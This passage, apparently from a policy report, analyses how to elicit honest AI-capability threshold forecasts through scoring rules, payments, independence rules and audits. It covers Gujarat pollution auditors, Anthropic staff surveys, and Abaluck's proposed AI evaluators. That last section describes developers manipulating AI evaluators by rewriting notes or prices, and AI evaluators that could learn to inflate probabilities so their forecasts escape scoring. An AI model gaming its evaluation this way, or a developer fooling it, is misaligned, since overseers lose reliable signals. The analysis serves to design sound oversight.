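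Raising the evaluator's payments strengthens the incentive to report honestly, but it also makes their pay vary more with luck. At $10,000 per month of loss, the misreport costs the evaluator $250, while the payment for an honest report varies by up to $18,000 with the crossing date. Many evaluators would refuse such a contract. Even those who accept it may be willing to lose $250 to avoid an awkward conversation with a client.

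### Prizes for the best score

Many forecasting contests pay only the top scorers. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. It also changes forecasters' incentives, because someone whose expected score is slightly higher than everyone else's may still usually lose and be paid nothing.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one yes-or-no event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob gets the best score if the event happens, and Charlie does if it doesn't. Alice is the best forecaster of the three, but she can't win unless she also exaggerates.

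When evaluators report 10% quantiles, a prize for the lowest pinball loss encourages them to report dates that are too late. Suppose two evaluators share the belief in the running example. If one honestly reports 2 months and the other reports 5, the second wins whenever the crossing comes after month 4.7, which has a 76.5% chance. Each evaluator therefore wants to report a slightly later date than the other until both report 10 months, which is their median rather than the 10% quantile the institute asked for.

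Contestants do think this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Rankings can have the same effect without a cash prize. For example, the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave "superforecaster" status to its top 2%.

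More questions reduce the role of luck, and Metaculus guessed in a comment under the 2020 post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that more than 20 would probably be enough to make extreme forecasts unprofitable. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding questions doesn't always make contestants honest. If one forecaster knows that the true probabilities are 90% and the others answer about 50% to everything, the expert improves their chance of winning by reporting about 70%. This makes their score less variable, which protects their lead, and the advantage remains however many questions there are. The paper also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure of the other's answers.

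Prizes also discourage evaluators from sharing what they know. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a $50,000 tournament on AI progress whose organisers had to require at least three comments from each participant after the first round. One leading forecaster said they commented less in tournaments with cash prizes because sharing put them at a disadvantage. An institute that wants evaluators to discuss their evidence before revising their estimates shouldn't make them compete for one prize.

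If evaluators can choose their questions, they may also avoid the most useful ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%. The institute can prevent this by requiring everyone to answer every question.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is to draw the winner at random and give better forecasters better odds. With $n$ forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

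$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(S_i - \text{average score of the others}\Bigr).$$

Forecaster $i$'s report doesn't affect the other forecasters' scores, so $i$ can improve $i$'s chance of winning only by raising $i$'s own expected score. If the score is proper, an honest report maximizes that expected score. Under the quadratic score (one minus the squared error), Alice now has a 38.7% chance of winning, and Bob and Charlie each have 30.7%.

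This also works for quantiles if the institute limits the possible dates and converts the pinball loss to a score between 0 and 1. But it rewards skill only weakly. In the running example, an evaluator who reports 2 months has a 50.6% chance of beating one who reports 5, which is much better than 23.5% but still close to even.

For several questions, the institute can average each evaluator's odds and hold one draw. Honesty is the best strategy even if the questions are related, but no evaluator's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of evaluators, so the limit is 10% with 20 evaluators. Witkowski and colleagues' other version holds a separate draw for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty is the best strategy in this version only if learning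 about one question wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

Frongillo and colleagues proved that this version needs far fewer questions than the original analysis suggested. They also proposed a single draw in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to $e^{\eta T}$, where $T$ is their total score and $\eta$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Honest reporting isn't exactly optimal in this draw, but any report more than $4\eta$ from the forecaster's true probability is worse than some other report, whatever the other forecasters do.

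Their formulas give the following numbers of independent yes-or-no questions as enough for a 95% chance of choosing a near-best forecaster. A near-best forecaster's probabilities have an average squared error within 0.1 of the lowest.

| Method | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| One draw per question, original analysis | 530,000 | 18 million |
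| One draw per question, Frongillo and colleagues' analysis | 70,000 | 440,000 |
| Single draw with odds proportional to $e^{\eta T}$ | 130,000 | 170,000 |

The true requirements may be lower, since these are the numbers that the proofs can guarantee. But the standard is loose, because a forecaster who is wrong by 30 percentage points on every question has a squared error of only 0.09 and would count as near-best. The single draw has an advantage in large contests because its requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the guarantee to groups of related questions, but the number needed then grows with the square of the group size.

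No institute will have thousands of threshold questions. With the $\eta$ used in the table, 0.0025, reports stay within one percentage point of the truth, but after a dozen questions a forecaster who was exactly right every time would have only 3% better odds of winning than one who was completely wrong every time. An institute with so few questions would do better to pay each evaluator for their own score and judge who is best partly from calibration questions and past work.

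### Paying for effort

A lottery with nearly equal odds preserves the incentive to report honestly but gives evaluators little reason to put in effort. Payments based on individual scores can have the same weakness. Suppose a $20,000 test would reveal whether the crossing in the running example will come in the first 10 months or the second 10. Depending on the result, the evaluator's honest 10% quantile would become 1 month or 11 months, and their expected pinball loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.45 months. If their payment fell by $100 for each month of loss, running the $20,000 test would raise their expected payment by only $45.

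The developer would gain much more. At the costs given above, and with safeguards that take four months to build, the test would reduce its expected cost by about $3.25 million. The evaluator would be willing to pay for the test only if the institute raised the rate above $44,000 per month of loss. Kiefer notes that the size of the reward affects how much effort the expert puts in, but not which quantile is best to report.

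Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, presents work with George Noarov and Matthew Weinberg on scoring rules that encourage precision. In their model, an expert predicts the probability that a biased coin lands heads and can flip it first, at a fixed cost per flip. The expert keeps flipping until another flip would cost more than it adds to the expected payment. Every proper rule gives the expert an incentive to report honestly, but some lead the expert to flip more before reporting.

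An evaluator who tests a model has a similar choice. Suppose they must predict whether the model will succeed on its next attempt at a task, and can run trial attempts for $c$ dollars each. The institute deducts $B$ dollars times the squared error from their fee. If the true success rate is $x$, then $n$ trials leave an average squared error of about $x(1-x)/n$ in the estimated rate. The evaluator minimises

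$$\frac{B\,x(1-x)}{n} + cn, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n = \sqrt{\frac{B\,x(1-x)}{c}}.$$

With $B$ at $100,000, trials at $10 each and a success rate of 50%, the evaluator runs about 50 trials, and the estimate is typically wrong by 7 percentage points. Halving that error takes 200 trials. To get them, the institute would have to raise $B$ sixteenfold, to $1.6 million, whereas buying the extra 150 trials directly would cost $1,500.

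The shape of the rule matters as well as the amount. If $G(x)$ is the expected payment for an honest report of $x$, Neyman and his co-authors measure a rule by its incentivization index, which for the average size of the error is

$$\int_0^1 \left(\frac{x(1-x)}{G''(x)}\right)^{1/4} dx.$$

A lower index means a smaller expected error when each flip costs little. The second derivative $G''$ measures how sharply the expected payment curves, and more curvature makes a refined estimate more valuable. One rule has the lowest index, and some simpler polynomial rules do almost as well. Larger payments are a weak remedy because the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the payment, so doubling payments reduces it by only about 16%.

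A scoring rule designed for one particular test can encourage more effort. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that common rules such as the quadratic score can be very far from the best available. Suppose an evaluator thinks a crossing this year is 50% likely, and a test would change that to either 20% or 80%. If the institute can pay at most $1,000, running the test raises the evaluator's expected payment by $90 under the quadratic score, and by $300 under a rule that pays $1,000 for correctly answering "yes" or "no". But under the yes-or-no rule, the evaluator would answer "yes" whether they thought the crossing was 60% or 80% likely, so the institute would get more effort but a less detailed estimate.

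These models assume that more effort produces more evidence of the same kind, but thorough capability elicitation often requires finding a better method. In the GPT-4 Turbo test described earlier, thousands of extra trials with the old software would only have given a more precise estimate near 5%, missing the 71% that better software achieved. An institute that pays only for precision could therefore get a precise estimate that understates what the model can do.

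Paying for the work directly is usually cheaper and more reliable. A contract can cover computing and specialist staff, set a minimum number of attempts, and require evaluators to try several methods and submit their logs. The institute can also pay a bonus to a second team that gets a substantially better result from the same model, to encourage it to look for methods the first team missed. A modest payment based on the forecast's score can encourage evaluators to use the evidence carefully.

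The test that resolves the question needs the same funding. If evaluators expect that test to use weak methods, they get their best expected score by forecasting a late result, whatever they found in their own work.

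## Evaluators with a stake in the estimate

Paying evaluators by their scores encourages honest quantiles only if they have little else at stake in the estimate, and many have a lot. A developer's engineer may own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed, and a testing firm may need the developer to renew its contract. These interests can be worth thousands of times more than the payment for a good forecast.

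### Who gains from early and late dates

An estimate that models will cross a threshold late gives regulators less reason to demand safeguards now, which benefits anyone who profits from releasing models quickly. Some evaluators also benefit from estimates that predict an early crossing.

| Evaluator | Reasons to give a late date | Reasons to give an early date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | A delayed release may reduce the value of their shares | A safety team can ask for a bigger budget, and a nearly dangerous model sounds impressive to investors |
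| Contractor | The developer may not renew the contract of a firm that causes delays | An approaching threshold means more testing work |
| Non-profit tester | The developer may withdraw access to its models | Donors who fear catastrophes may give more |
| Government institute | Ministers may want to attract AI companies | The public will blame the institute for a danger it missed |
| Outside forecaster | A false alarm damages their reputation | An early warning that comes true can make their name |
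| AI evaluator | Its maker may be the developer it is judging | Its maker may be a competitor of that developer |

Evaluators don't always follow these incentives, and the table doesn't show how strong each one is. But it does show that removing developers' money would leave many other incentives in place. For example, a non-profit that refuses all fees from developers still needs access to their unreleased models.

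### How far a stake moves the answer

Suppose an evaluator gains $B$ dollars for each month later they put the 10% quantile, and the institute deducts $p$ dollars from their fee for each month of pinball loss. Moving the report $q$ later changes their expected income by

$$B - p\,\bigl(F(q) - 0.1\bigr)$$

per month, so their best report is the date at which

$$F(q) = 0.1 + \frac{B}{p}.$$

If $p$ is $100 and $B$ is $10, the evaluator reports their 20% quantile as the 10% quantile. In the running example, this moves the reported estimate from 2 months to 4. The evaluator gains $20 from the later date and loses $10 in expected score, for a net gain of $10. Given the developer's costs stated earlier, planning for month 4 instead of month 2 raises its expected cost by $1 million.

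Real stakes could easily be larger. If an employee owns $1 million of shares and each month added to the estimate raises the shares' value by 0.01%, $B$ is $100, which is more than the $90 at which the evaluator does best by giving the latest date the form allows. To keep the distortion to one percentage point, the institute would have to charge $10,000 per month of loss, which many evaluators would refuse.

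Pressure towards alarm works the same way, with $B$ negative. If a contractor gains $5 for each month they move their estimate earlier, they report the 5% quantile, or 1 month. If they gain $10 for each month, they give today as their estimate.

Evaluators often care more about a decision than about the date. Suppose a regulator will pause training if the reported 10% quantile is earlier than month 4. The evaluator in the running example can avoid the pause by reporting 4 months instead of 2, at an expected cost of $10. An evaluator who thinks the crossing is equally likely at any time in the next 30 months has an honest 10% quantile of 3 months, and can report 4 instead at an expected cost of less than $2.

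### Paying for unwelcome answers

If the institute knows what an evaluator stands to lose, it can pay them that amount. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall that the forecaster's relative owns. The mayor sets the payment so that, together with the forecaster's stake in the decision, it works like a proper score. Similarly, a capability tester who would lose a $50,000 contract if the regulator paused training would receive $50,000 if their threshold estimate caused the pause.

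The compensation has to match the stake closely. If the tester would lose only $30,000, the arrangement leaves them $20,000 better off for raising the alarm. Even if they thought the crossing equally likely at any time in the next 200 months, which makes their honest 10% quantile 20 months, reporting just under 4 months would lose them only about $64 in expected score. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who is unsure of an expert's interests can't in general guarantee honesty, though limits on that uncertainty also limit how far the expert will misreport.

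Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove a broader version of this problem. If experts have outside interests and their reports affect the decision at all, no payment scheme with a finite budget can always produce the decision that honest reports would have produced. In their example, a city asks experts for the probability of a flood and spends on barriers in proportion to the average answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error in the city's spending that no scheme can rule out is

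$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, $\beta$ the budget for paying them, $\ell$ the extra spending for each unit of probability and $n$ the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the error, and so does doubling the number of experts if $\gamma$ stays the same. Making the decision twice as responsive to the forecasts quadruples it. A rule that pauses training the moment an estimate passes a fixed date is about as responsive as a decision can be, so it invites manipulation.

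Their solution is to concentrate the payments where the decision is most sensitive. An institute can do this with the transformed pinball loss described earlier, by counting each month between months 2 and 4 fifty times. The score stays proper, and the false report of 4 months costs the evaluator $500 instead of $10. That penalty is still too small to deter an evaluator who stands to gain a $50,000 contract.

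Bribes are easier to prevent than interests the evaluator already has, because a third party will pay a bribe only if changing the decision is worth more to it than the bribe. With a large enough budget, the institute can make bribery unprofitable and get honest reports. But Wüthrich and colleagues point out that adding experts without increasing the budget weakens each expert's incentive to put in effort.

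### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Removing a conflict of interest often costs less than paying evaluators enough to overcome it. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, polluting plants in Gujarat had hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* puts the average cost of a full audit at 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

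The sample contained 473 plants. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

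Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. For particulates, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. These auditors favoured readings just below the limit, much as an evaluator might report a date just late enough to avoid a pause. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it the most.

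Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Ordinary professional rules hadn't been enough to ensure truthful reporting. Auditors already needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years. They could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

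The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency still brings in customers, even if somebody checks the readings. 3ie, which helped to fund the study, reports that the regulator began changing its rules in response.

The experiment is a better guide to testing models than to forecasting crossings, because another team can repeat a test within two weeks but can't check a 10% quantile by measuring it again. An institute that copied the Gujarat system could repeat a fifth of its evaluators' tests, but it would still have to judge their forecasts by scoring them.

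### Independence rules for AI evaluators

The European AI Office wants outside evaluators to have managerial, financial and operational independence, which would remove different parts of their stake. If developers paid into a central fund and the AI Office assigned the evaluators, a testing firm could no longer win work by being lenient. A ban on owning developers' shares would remove evaluators' equity stake. Neither rule would stop a developer from answering a difficult evaluator slowly and limiting its access, which could damage the firm's work as much as losing the contract.

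A law that required audits but let each developer choose and pay its auditor would repeat Gujarat's old system. Random assignment would also be harder for AI than for factories. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber threats. If only three were qualified, each would expect to audit the same developer again soon.

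Evaluators embedded inside a developer would depend on the daily goodwill of the people they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The regulator could limit this dependence by paying the evaluators, fixing the length of their stay in advance and giving them a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

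Barnett and Thiergart would change developers' incentives instead. They want developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, including the assumption that evaluators can forecast future abilities accurately, and to stop development if the justification fails. Developers would then benefit from funding good forecasts, because they could no longer continue while saying "we don't know." But they would also benefit from evaluators who overstate their certainty, so the proposal needs independent reviewers at least as much as the current system does.

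### Blame for misses and false alarms

Government institutes have no shares to protect, but they fear blame. Within a few years, critics attacked American intelligence agencies for failing to warn of the September 2001 attacks, then for warning of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that didn't exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that agencies respond to such criticism by changing how readily they warn, without getting better at telling real dangers from false ones. They warn more readily after a miss, which produces false alarms, then become more reluctant when criticized for those and eventually miss something again.

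Suppose an agency sums up its evidence in a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score averages 0 when there is no danger and 1.5 when there is.

| Policy | Real dangers that the agency warns about | False alarms when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warn when the score is above 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| Warn when the score is above 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| Better evidence (average of 2 when there is danger), warn above 1.5 | 69% | 7% |

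Blaming the agency moves it between the first two rows. Only better evidence or analysis can produce the third row, where the agency warns of more real dangers without raising more false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how much room intelligence agencies have to improve, and they call their curves speculative.

The same cycle could go unnoticed in a good calibration record. Suppose an institute asks for 10% quantiles, and its evaluators report their 5% quantiles after a public miss and their 15% quantiles after a false alarm. If they do each half the time, crossings come before the reported dates in 10% of cases, so the evaluators look perfectly calibrated even though they never gave the developer a 10% quantile.

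Agencies under attack also have a reason to keep their forecasts vague, since vague forecasts are harder to criticize. Many analysts are held accountable more for following procedures than for being right, according to the summary of Tetlock and Mellers' work in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011). Tetlock and Mellers recommend accuracy measures that keep judgments of probability separate from judgments about which error is worse. They also want opposing camps to agree in advance on tests that could prove either of them wrong. For a threshold, people who think the regulator is too alarmist or too relaxed could agree on the question and the scoring method before anyone estimates a date. Neither side could then fault an evaluator just because one crossing came before a 10% quantile.

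### Anthropic's staff surveys

Developers sometimes rely on their own staff's judgment because they have run out of useful tests. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, which would have been a sign that AI might soon automate AI research. Most tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job, and therefore that the overall risk from automated research was very low.

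The survey also asked whether the model could fill the role within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR noted that one of the 16 respondents never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, and expected Anthropic to correct its report to make this clear. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, among other problems. It judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR had depended on Anthropic for non-public material, so in at least this case an outside evaluator published an unwelcome judgment despite having access to lose.

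In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi criticised Anthropic for releasing the model based on an employee survey once its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the higher threshold. He still thought releasing it under the existing safeguards was correct.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, includes another internal survey, this time of 18 people. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that one of them thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's test results, reports that four gave the model a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its supporting software.

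Even if the 18 were a random sample of research staff, the share of all staff who would have agreed with the one could be from 0.1% to 27%, with 95% confidence. For the four, the range is 6% to 48%. A larger survey would narrow these ranges but wouldn't fix the more basic problem that a share of respondents isn't a probability, as with the predicted share of LEAP panelists. One "yes" in 18 doesn't mean a 6% chance that the model meets the threshold, because the one employee may have given the model a task that the other 17 never tried.

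The second question is close to a request for a quantile. An employee who sees a 50% chance within three months has a median of three months, and presumably a much earlier 10% quantile. The count of four doesn't show whether the other 14 thought the chance was 45% or 1%. Asking all 18 for a 10% quantile would have shown this, as well as how soon Anthropic might need stronger safeguards.

Staff know the model better than anyone outside, but they also know that saying it has crossed a threshold could delay their employer's product. They may also be biased the other way, because people who build AI may overrate it. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview suggested that the model made its staff about four times as productive, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what the number meant. On one reading, the model benefits the company as much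 as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. If that were true, the post argues, AI progress would probably be much faster. An outside body could collect employees' answers anonymously and publish the full spread, which would reduce the pressure from managers but not the effect of owning shares.

### Evaluators who control the tests

An evaluator can improve their score by forecasting the outcome better or by changing it. Wüthrich and colleagues describe an employee who predicts that a software product will be late and then sabotages the work to delay it. An evaluator who also runs the tests can change the recorded outcome without sabotage, by using weak methods to record a crossing late or by interpreting an unclear result generously to record one early.

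The pinball loss for a 10% quantile makes recording a crossing late much more profitable than recording it early. Suppose the evaluator estimated 2 months and pays $100 per month of loss. If the model crosses the threshold in month 1, recording the crossing a month late saves the evaluator $90. If the crossing would come after month 2, recording it a month sooner saves only $10. The penalty is meant to produce early warnings, but it rewards the evaluator nine times as much for hiding an early crossing, which the developer most urgently needs to know about.

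Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for actions the institute doesn't want. In the running example, the institute could deduct a further $90 for each month that passes before the recorded crossing. This charge doesn't depend on the report, so honest reporting is still optimal, and it cancels the gain from hiding an early crossing. But it averages $900, ten times the expected pinball loss, and the institute would have to raise the fee to match. With several forecasters, the institute needs such a charge for each one who could interfere. Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the cost of a scheme that never rewards unwanted actions, relative to an ordinary one, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

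The extra charge also rewards evaluators for announcing crossings that haven't happened. If the evaluator can record any date, no payment can discourage them both from recording a crossing too early and from recording it too late. Such a payment would have to be the same for every recorded date, so it couldn't score the estimate.

The people who forecast a crossing shouldn't run the test that resolves it. If too few people can do the work to keep the roles separate, a second team can repeat some of the tests. If that team repeats one in five at random and always finds a hidden crossing, a fine of more than $450 outweighs, on average, a $90 gain from hiding one. For a developer that could lose $50 million from a delayed release, the fine would have to exceed $250 million.

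### Warnings that prevent the crossing

Even an evaluator with no control over the tests can affect the outcome if someone acts on the estimate. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the September 2001 attacks would not have happened if an intelligence agency had possessed usable information about them. A warning of the attacks would then have looked mistaken.

Suppose the regulator pauses training if the reported 10% quantile is earlier than month 4, and that a pause would delay the crossing by five years. If the evaluator in the running example honestly reports 2 months, the regulator pauses training and the true 10% quantile becomes 62 months. If the evaluator reports 62 months, the regulator does nothing and the true quantile is 2 months again, so no date is correct once the evaluator has reported it. The evaluator also has an incentive to reassure, because the honest warning leads to an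 expected penalty of $680, while a report of 4 months costs only $100.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules for yes-or-no forecasts can reward experts for manipulating events through their predictions. It also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in the paper's model.

#### Conditional questions

The institute can ask when the crossing would come if training continued as planned, and cancel the question if the regulator orders a pause. An evaluator whose warning leads to a pause then pays no penalty, whether the warning was honest or false. For example, an evaluator who thinks the crossing equally likely at any time in the next 200 months has an honest 10% quantile of 20 months and an expected penalty of $900. By reporting 3 months instead, they trigger a pause, cancel the question and keep the whole fee. Evaluators who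 had a reason to reassure under the unconditional question now have a reason to raise alarm, especially if they know little.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a general problem in which an expert scored on accuracy can get a better score by steering the decision maker towards the action with the more predictable result. His remedy is to score several experts against each other, so that one gains what another loses. If two evaluators have the same evidence, each expects to break even whatever the regulator does, so neither gains by influencing the decision. An evaluator with private evidence about one option might still want the regulator to choose it, since they would have an advantage there.

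#### Occasional random decisions

The regulator could also ignore the forecasts occasionally. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions in passing that random mechanisms have attractive properties when forecasts guide decisions. Suppose the regulator lets training continue in a random one in 20 of the cases where an estimate calls for a pause, and multiplies the evaluator's penalty by 20 in those cases. The expected penalty is then the same as if training always continued. The uncertain evaluator now pays about $972 on average for falsely reporting 3 months, compared with $900 for honestly reporting 20 months.

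Keeping evaluators honest this way is too risky for dangerous models, because one in 20 of the training runs that evaluators had flagged would go ahead just to get a measurement. Making exceptions rarer reduces the danger but raises the multiplier, and with one exception in 1,000, an evaluator could owe almost $2 million on a single question. Random decisions are better suited to small measures, such as an extra round of tests or a two-week delay, where a wrong choice does limited harm.

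#### Decision scoring rules

The regulator can ask the expert which option is best and what will happen if it is chosen, instead of asking what would happen under every option. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study payments that make it best for the expert to answer both questions honestly. The regulator follows the recommendation, observes the result and pays the expert accordingly. The simplest such payment is a fixed share of the regulator's benefit, which makes the expert want the same decision as the regulator.

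The regulator has to put a value on the result, which is difficult when the main benefit of a pause is a disaster that doesn't happen. The expert's share of that value must also outweigh their other interests. If a pause is worth $1 billion to the public and the expert receives one ten-thousandth of that, the payment only offsets a $100,000 loss on the expert's stock. This method also doesn't test what would have happened under the options the expert rejected, so the regulator still can't learn when the crossing would have come without a pause.

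### Abaluck's AI evaluators

Abaluck proposes a system that would face both problems in full. A government agency or its contractor would run a set of AI evaluators with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans continued. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in developing more capable models. The pause would end once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

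An AI evaluator owns no shares and needs no new contract, and with read-only access it cannot weaken a test or delay a result. The developer then has the main opportunity for manipulation, because it decides what to record. Abaluck proposes auditing the records, with heavy civil penalties and possible criminal liability for deliberate concealment. He would also use evaluator models from several makers, hide from developers which ones were in use, and trigger alerts if an evaluator communicated with a developer's models.

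Secrecy will be hard to keep when only a few companies make models good enough for the job. A developer could give its research notes to all the likely evaluators and rewrite the notes until the estimated risk fell, which it couldn't do with a human inspector. The agency could make this harder by training its evaluators further on confidential data, so that the public versions would be poor predictors of the evaluators' answers.

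Abaluck also wants the evaluators to take account of prediction-market prices. Developers could then have another way to influence the evaluators, by manipulating those prices. Wüthrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which manipulated prices stayed distorted for 60 days, especially in small markets.

The harder problem is that a pause prevents anyone from checking the forecasts that triggered it, because Abaluck's forecasts are conditional on development continuing. If the trigger were 10%, the agency could learn over time whether its evaluators' 5% forecasts were reliable, but it would rarely test a forecast of 12%. Abaluck suggests checking the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, and comparing them with proven human forecasters before using them. This is sensible, but an evaluator can be good at predicting release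 dates and still be bad at predicting biological attacks. Barnett and Thiergart warn that there may be too few generations of models before a dangerous one for a useful record.

If the agency trains the evaluators by rewarding accuracy only on questions that resolve, it could favour models that give high probabilities when the outcome is uncertain, because a high probability can lead to a pause, which stops the question from resolving. The agency can avoid this by training only on forecasts that nobody acted on.

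Random errors could also set off the tripwire. Abaluck suggests the headline figure could be the highest of the estimated risks. Suppose the dashboard tracks ten risks, each with a true probability of 5%, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At least one estimate will exceed 10% about 6% of the time. With weekly updates and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 96%. Errors from the same models would probably persist from week to week, which would make false alarms less frequent but longer. The agency could require the estimate to stay high for several weeks before a pause, but this would delay the pause if the danger was real.

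The agency could make the response more gradual. A lower forecast probability could trigger extra tests by an independent team while development continued. Those tests would show whether a model had crossed the threshold, so the forecast could still be scored. A developer would also gain less by manipulating an estimate that led only to more testing. The agency would pause development only at higher probabilities or when the tests confirmed a crossing.

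## How past forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

Very few forecasts of when a model would cross a developer's threshold have resolved. Resolved forecasts of benchmark scores are more common, and in one case forecasters predicted how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. These results are the best guide to how far a developer can trust the dates an evaluator forecasts. But most concern medians, and a developer deciding when to start work on safeguards needs the 10% quantile.

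### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

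| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad question most resembles a threshold question because it asked for a date. If 2.3% and 8.6% are the chances the two groups gave to a gold by the time one was achieved, the gold came before both groups' 10% quantiles, and a developer who had planned to be ready by either of those dates would have been late.

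Experts did better than superforecasters on all four questions. If the questions were independent, these outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which probably raised all four results. If the four questions carry only as much information as one, the ratio falls to about 3, which is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better.

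Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters made up for being less accurate on some questions by being more accurate on those where little changed. For example, the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

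Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the trend line either. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such formulas. An institute should still score a trend line alongside its evaluators, because otherwise it can't tell whether their judgment adds accuracy.

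### Matching expert virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. In one question, participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, as measured by the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

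Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. A regulator who relied on the experts' median dates would have expected to have at least five years to prepare for this fivefold increase in risk.

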